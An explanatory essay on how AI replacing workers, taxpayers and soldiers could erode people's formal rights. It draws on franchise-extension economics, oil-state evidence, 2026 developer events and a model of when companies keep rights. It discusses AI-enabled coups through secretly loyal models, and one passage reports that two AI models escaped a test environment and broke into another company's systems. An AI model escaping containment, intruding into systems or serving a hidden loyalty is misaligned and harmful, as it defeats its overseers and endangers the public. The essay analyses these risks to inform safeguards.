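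## Whether formal rights hold when AI replaces the people who hold them

A company or government often gives people rights because it needs their work, money or obedience. If AI systems supply those things instead, people may keep their formal rights but lose the means to defend them. This hasn't happened on a large scale, so the best evidence comes from nineteenth-century Europe, where elites came to share power, and from modern countries that depend on oil revenue.

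### Why elites gave poorer people the vote

Elites in several European countries let poorer men vote, although they expected higher taxes to follow. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that they did it to prevent revolutions. The vote was more convincing than a promise of money because it was harder to take back.

In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority. In most years the poor can't gain from a revolt. Occasionally, during a war or an economic slump, a revolt would succeed, though it would destroy part of the country's wealth. The elite can respond by handing out money, but it will stop once the danger has passed. Or it can extend the vote, after which the poor majority sets taxes every year.

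As an illustration, suppose a poor person receives 50 a year without help from the rich, 70 with the highest taxes the rich can't avoid, and 62.5 after a revolution. Let q be the chance that the poor are able to revolt in any later year, and let δ be the discount factor, as before. If the poor can revolt now, and the elite pays only in years when they can, the average yearly value of these handouts to a poor person is

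70 − 20δ(1 − q)

The second term is what he loses in quiet years, when the payments stop. With δ at 0.9 and q at 10%, the handouts are worth 53.8, so he prefers a revolution. The vote is worth 70, so he accepts it, and the elite would rather grant it than lose everything. If q is 80%, the handouts are worth 66.4, enough to prevent a revolution, so the elite can keep the vote to itself. A lasting right therefore matters most to people who can threaten the elite only briefly.

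The history fits this fairly well. Earl Grey, the British prime minister, described his 1832 reform as a way "to prevent the necessity of revolution." The 1867 reform followed riots in London's Hyde Park and raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.52 million. Germany had the largest left-wing party in Europe, so its rulers faced a more constant threat. They introduced a welfare state but kept real power from parliament until after the First World War.

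Riots were common in the nineteenth century, though, so some unrest would have preceded almost any reform. Lizzeri and Persico (2004), in *Why did the elites extend the suffrage?*, suggest instead that part of the elite wanted more voters because politicians would then spend more on public goods and less on favours. Acemoglu and Robinson themselves attribute women's suffrage in Britain mostly to changing social values. The suffragettes bombed railway stations, but they could not have overthrown the state. If people can win rights without the power to overthrow the state, they may also be able to keep them without it.

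The model assumes that the elite can't withdraw the vote later, but in France it did. Men gained the vote after the revolution of 1848. The army crushed a workers' uprising in Paris that June, and restrictions introduced in 1850 took the vote away from 2.8 million men. A right is a stronger commitment than a handout only if the elite would lose something by withdrawing it.

### How AI could weaken people's bargaining power

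*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that elections are only part of what makes governments responsive. Governments also need people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and run public offices, and these people can refuse. If AI systems did most of the work, governments could raise money from AI profits and police a country with far fewer officers. Elections could continue, but politicians would lose less by ignoring voters. This could happen without anyone planning it, because each company or ministry has a reason to adopt AI if its competitors do.

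Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution could add to the problem. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people would depend on the government for their living while it no longer depended on them for revenue.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a related argument in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) but focus on the incentive to invest in people. A government that taxes wages gains when it builds a good school, because educated workers earn more. A government funded by oil gains much less, and one funded by AI might gain nothing. Companies would have the same reason to stop paying and training people.

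Outcomes have varied among oil states. Drago and Laine quote research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and had each kept the same ruler since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to nine per 1,000 births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Eibl and Hertog explain generous welfare in states like Oman by credible threats of revolt, much as Acemoglu and Robinson would. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

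In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine place more hope in institutions that exist before the money arrives. Norway was already a stable democracy with little corruption when it found oil, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that Norway and the Democratic Republic of Congo, another of the paper's examples, differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that institutions were the cause. That is right about those two countries, but Drago and Laine also cite a broader study, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those with strong democracies did not.

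*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about people who seize power on purpose. A coup normally needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and it can fail if enough of them refuse. A head of state could replace them with AI systems that obey only him. A developer's chief executive could secretly train models to be loyal to her and then sell them to the army. A small group could also keep the most capable models for itself and use them to plan a takeover.

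| Account | Whose refusal stops mattering | Does anyone intend to seize power? | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Workers, taxpayers, officials and consumers | Not necessarily | Measure human influence, limit AI's role and strengthen democratic processes |
| The Intelligence Curse | Workers and taxpayers | Not necessarily | Build strong institutions early and keep people economically useful |
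| Davidson and colleagues | Soldiers, officials and employees | Yes | Test models for secret loyalties and share access to the most capable ones |

The remedies can conflict. An income paid by the state would relieve the poverty that Drago and Laine fear but also create the dependence that worries Kulveit and colleagues. And an audit for secret loyalties would not stop a government from gradually losing interest in its citizens.

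Almost everyone would lose from such a concentration of power, including many of today's elites, so one would expect them to stop it. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar accepted that this is the strongest objection. She replied that AI might advance faster than institutions can respond, that people might not notice what was happening, and that large investment returns could buy off people who could resist. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that the gradual accounts also assume uninterrupted technological progress. If people used the leverage they still have to slow AI down, the later stages might never happen.

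### What AI employees asked for in July 2026

Employees of the leading developers have tried to use some of that leverage. On July 28, 2026, 1,134 of them published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing AI that automates AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the signatories he had spoken to didn't want a pause now but wanted to be able to have one later.

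The letter is weak evidence of employees' power over controllers, because some of the controllers signed it. The signers included Dario Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Nobody threatened to resign. In November 2023, by contrast, OpenAI's employees made a demand that its directors opposed and threatened to leave unless it was met.

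Almost a quarter of the signatories still chose not to be identified, perhaps because they feared their employers or just wanted to avoid publicity. An unofficial copy of the list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. The signatories were also a small part of the workforce. Even if all 1,134 had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up only about a fifth of its staff by the time of its listing.

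The day after the letter, Sam Altman said that he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws asked developers to coordinate their pace until they had made progress on safety. Amodei called for a slower pace the same month.

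It is unclear how much of this the employees caused. Shortly before the letter, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident also alarmed people outside the industry, and it probably explains OpenAI's later pause in its largest training run better than the letter does. By December, Congress still had not agreed on a law to create the tools the employees had asked for.

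Because the employees addressed the government, the letter didn't test whether they could make their own employers delay a model.

### How much of its own work Anthropic has automated

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic defined the measure and used its own models for the ratings. People supervised the work. Nolan notes that Anthropic had reported in June that Claude was writing the large majority of the code the company adopted.

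The 26% is a share of work, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic could lose 26% of its researchers without slowing its research. If the supervisors walked out, the work they supervise might stop too. For now, AI may even give a researcher more leverage, because the company loses more output when she leaves. Anthropic's measure doesn't estimate the more relevant figure, which is how much research the company could continue if most of its staff resigned.

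The rise from February is a better reason for concern than the level. If it continues, Anthropic may need far fewer people. Selectorate theory predicts that a smaller group would be cheaper to buy off, even though each member would be powerful. Employees who expected to be replaced might also be afraid to object, since losing their jobs would hurt them more than it would hurt someone with other offers.

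Employees in this position resemble the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model during a year of unrest, because they have power now but may not have it later. A promise to listen to them is like a handout, which can be withdrawn once they lose that power. OpenAI's original structure limited how much profit the company could keep and promised the rest to the world, but Drago and Laine point out that OpenAI moved to remove the limit. AI had not replaced OpenAI's staff by then, so the change doesn't confirm their theory, but it shows that a controller can withdraw a promise about the distant future before any money is due.

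Employees who want lasting influence would do better to ask for votes or vetoes while their employers still need them. OpenAI's staff won their dispute with the board in November 2023 but gained no permanent right to choose directors.

### What developers still depend on

A developer with no employees would still need chips, electricity, capital and customers. Anthropic's huge cloud computing contracts make it more dependent on revenue than a small laboratory would be. Governments can also cut off a developer's sales without employees having to strike. Nolan reports that American officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, shortly after export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models.

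But these dependencies mostly give power to chip makers, investors and officials, whose interests may differ from the public's. A chip maker, for example, earns more when developers train larger models. Customers are closer to the public, but most of them can spend only because they earn wages. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American national income at about 60%, and consumer spending at about 70% of the economy. As long as both shares stay near those levels, companies as a whole can't ignore ordinary people, even if a single developer can.

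Governments also still rely on their citizens for revenue. Drago and Laine note that in 2022, taxes on companies supplied on average only 11.5% of government revenue in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and about 75% in Saudi Arabia. A sharp rise in the share from AI companies would be an early warning, because a government that depended on a few developers for its budget would find it harder to regulate them.

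### Which rights would last longest

A controller who cares only about costs will respect a right as long as

K ≤ L + eP

Here K is what the right costs the company each year, for example through delayed releases. L is what the people who hold it could cost the company by leaving or striking. An outside body enforces the right with probability e and imposes a penalty P. If K is $2 billion, L is $5 billion, e is 50% and P is $3 billion, the company respects the right, because the expected cost of breaking it is $6.5 billion. If automation reduces L to $0.3 billion, that expected cost falls to $1.8 billion and the company drops the right. If the outside body enforced the right 90% of the time, the expected cost would be $3 billion and the company would keep the right.

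Outside enforcement has to become stronger as people's own leverage declines. Courts can provide it for people with almost no bargaining power. Clarence Gideon, a poor prisoner in Florida, sent the Supreme Court a handwritten petition, and in 1963 it ruled that states must provide a lawyer to anyone who faces serious criminal charges and can't afford one. Retired workers can also sue for their pensions long after their employer has stopped needing their work.

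A court also needs someone to carry out its decisions. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia resisted, the federal government didn't protect the Cherokee, and in 1838 soldiers forced most of those who remained to leave. People harmed by an AI model may be unable to get a ruling at all. For example, they have no right to sue to enforce Anthropic's public purpose.

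Rights that need the controller's continued cooperation are likely to disappear first. Facebook ended user voting after a ballot whose result it was free to ignore. Rights in a company's charter should last longer if the controller needs other people's consent to remove them. For example, any one of Anthropic's founders can prevent its trust from being removed, but the company's employees lose their special votes when the founders lose theirs.

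A legally required licence should last longer still, because it doesn't depend on users or workers being able to hurt the company. It would need to cover models that a developer uses internally as well as those it releases. Otherwise, a developer could use an unreleased model to automate its own research, or to help someone plan a coup, without a licence.

The outside body could fall under one person's control. A president who alone decided which models could operate might shut down his opponents' systems and keep the best models for the army. Hadshar therefore wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists, as well as the executive, to have access to frontier AI. If an independent agency and the courts shared the power to license models, licensing would be slower, but a president would have to overcome both to take away the public's protection.
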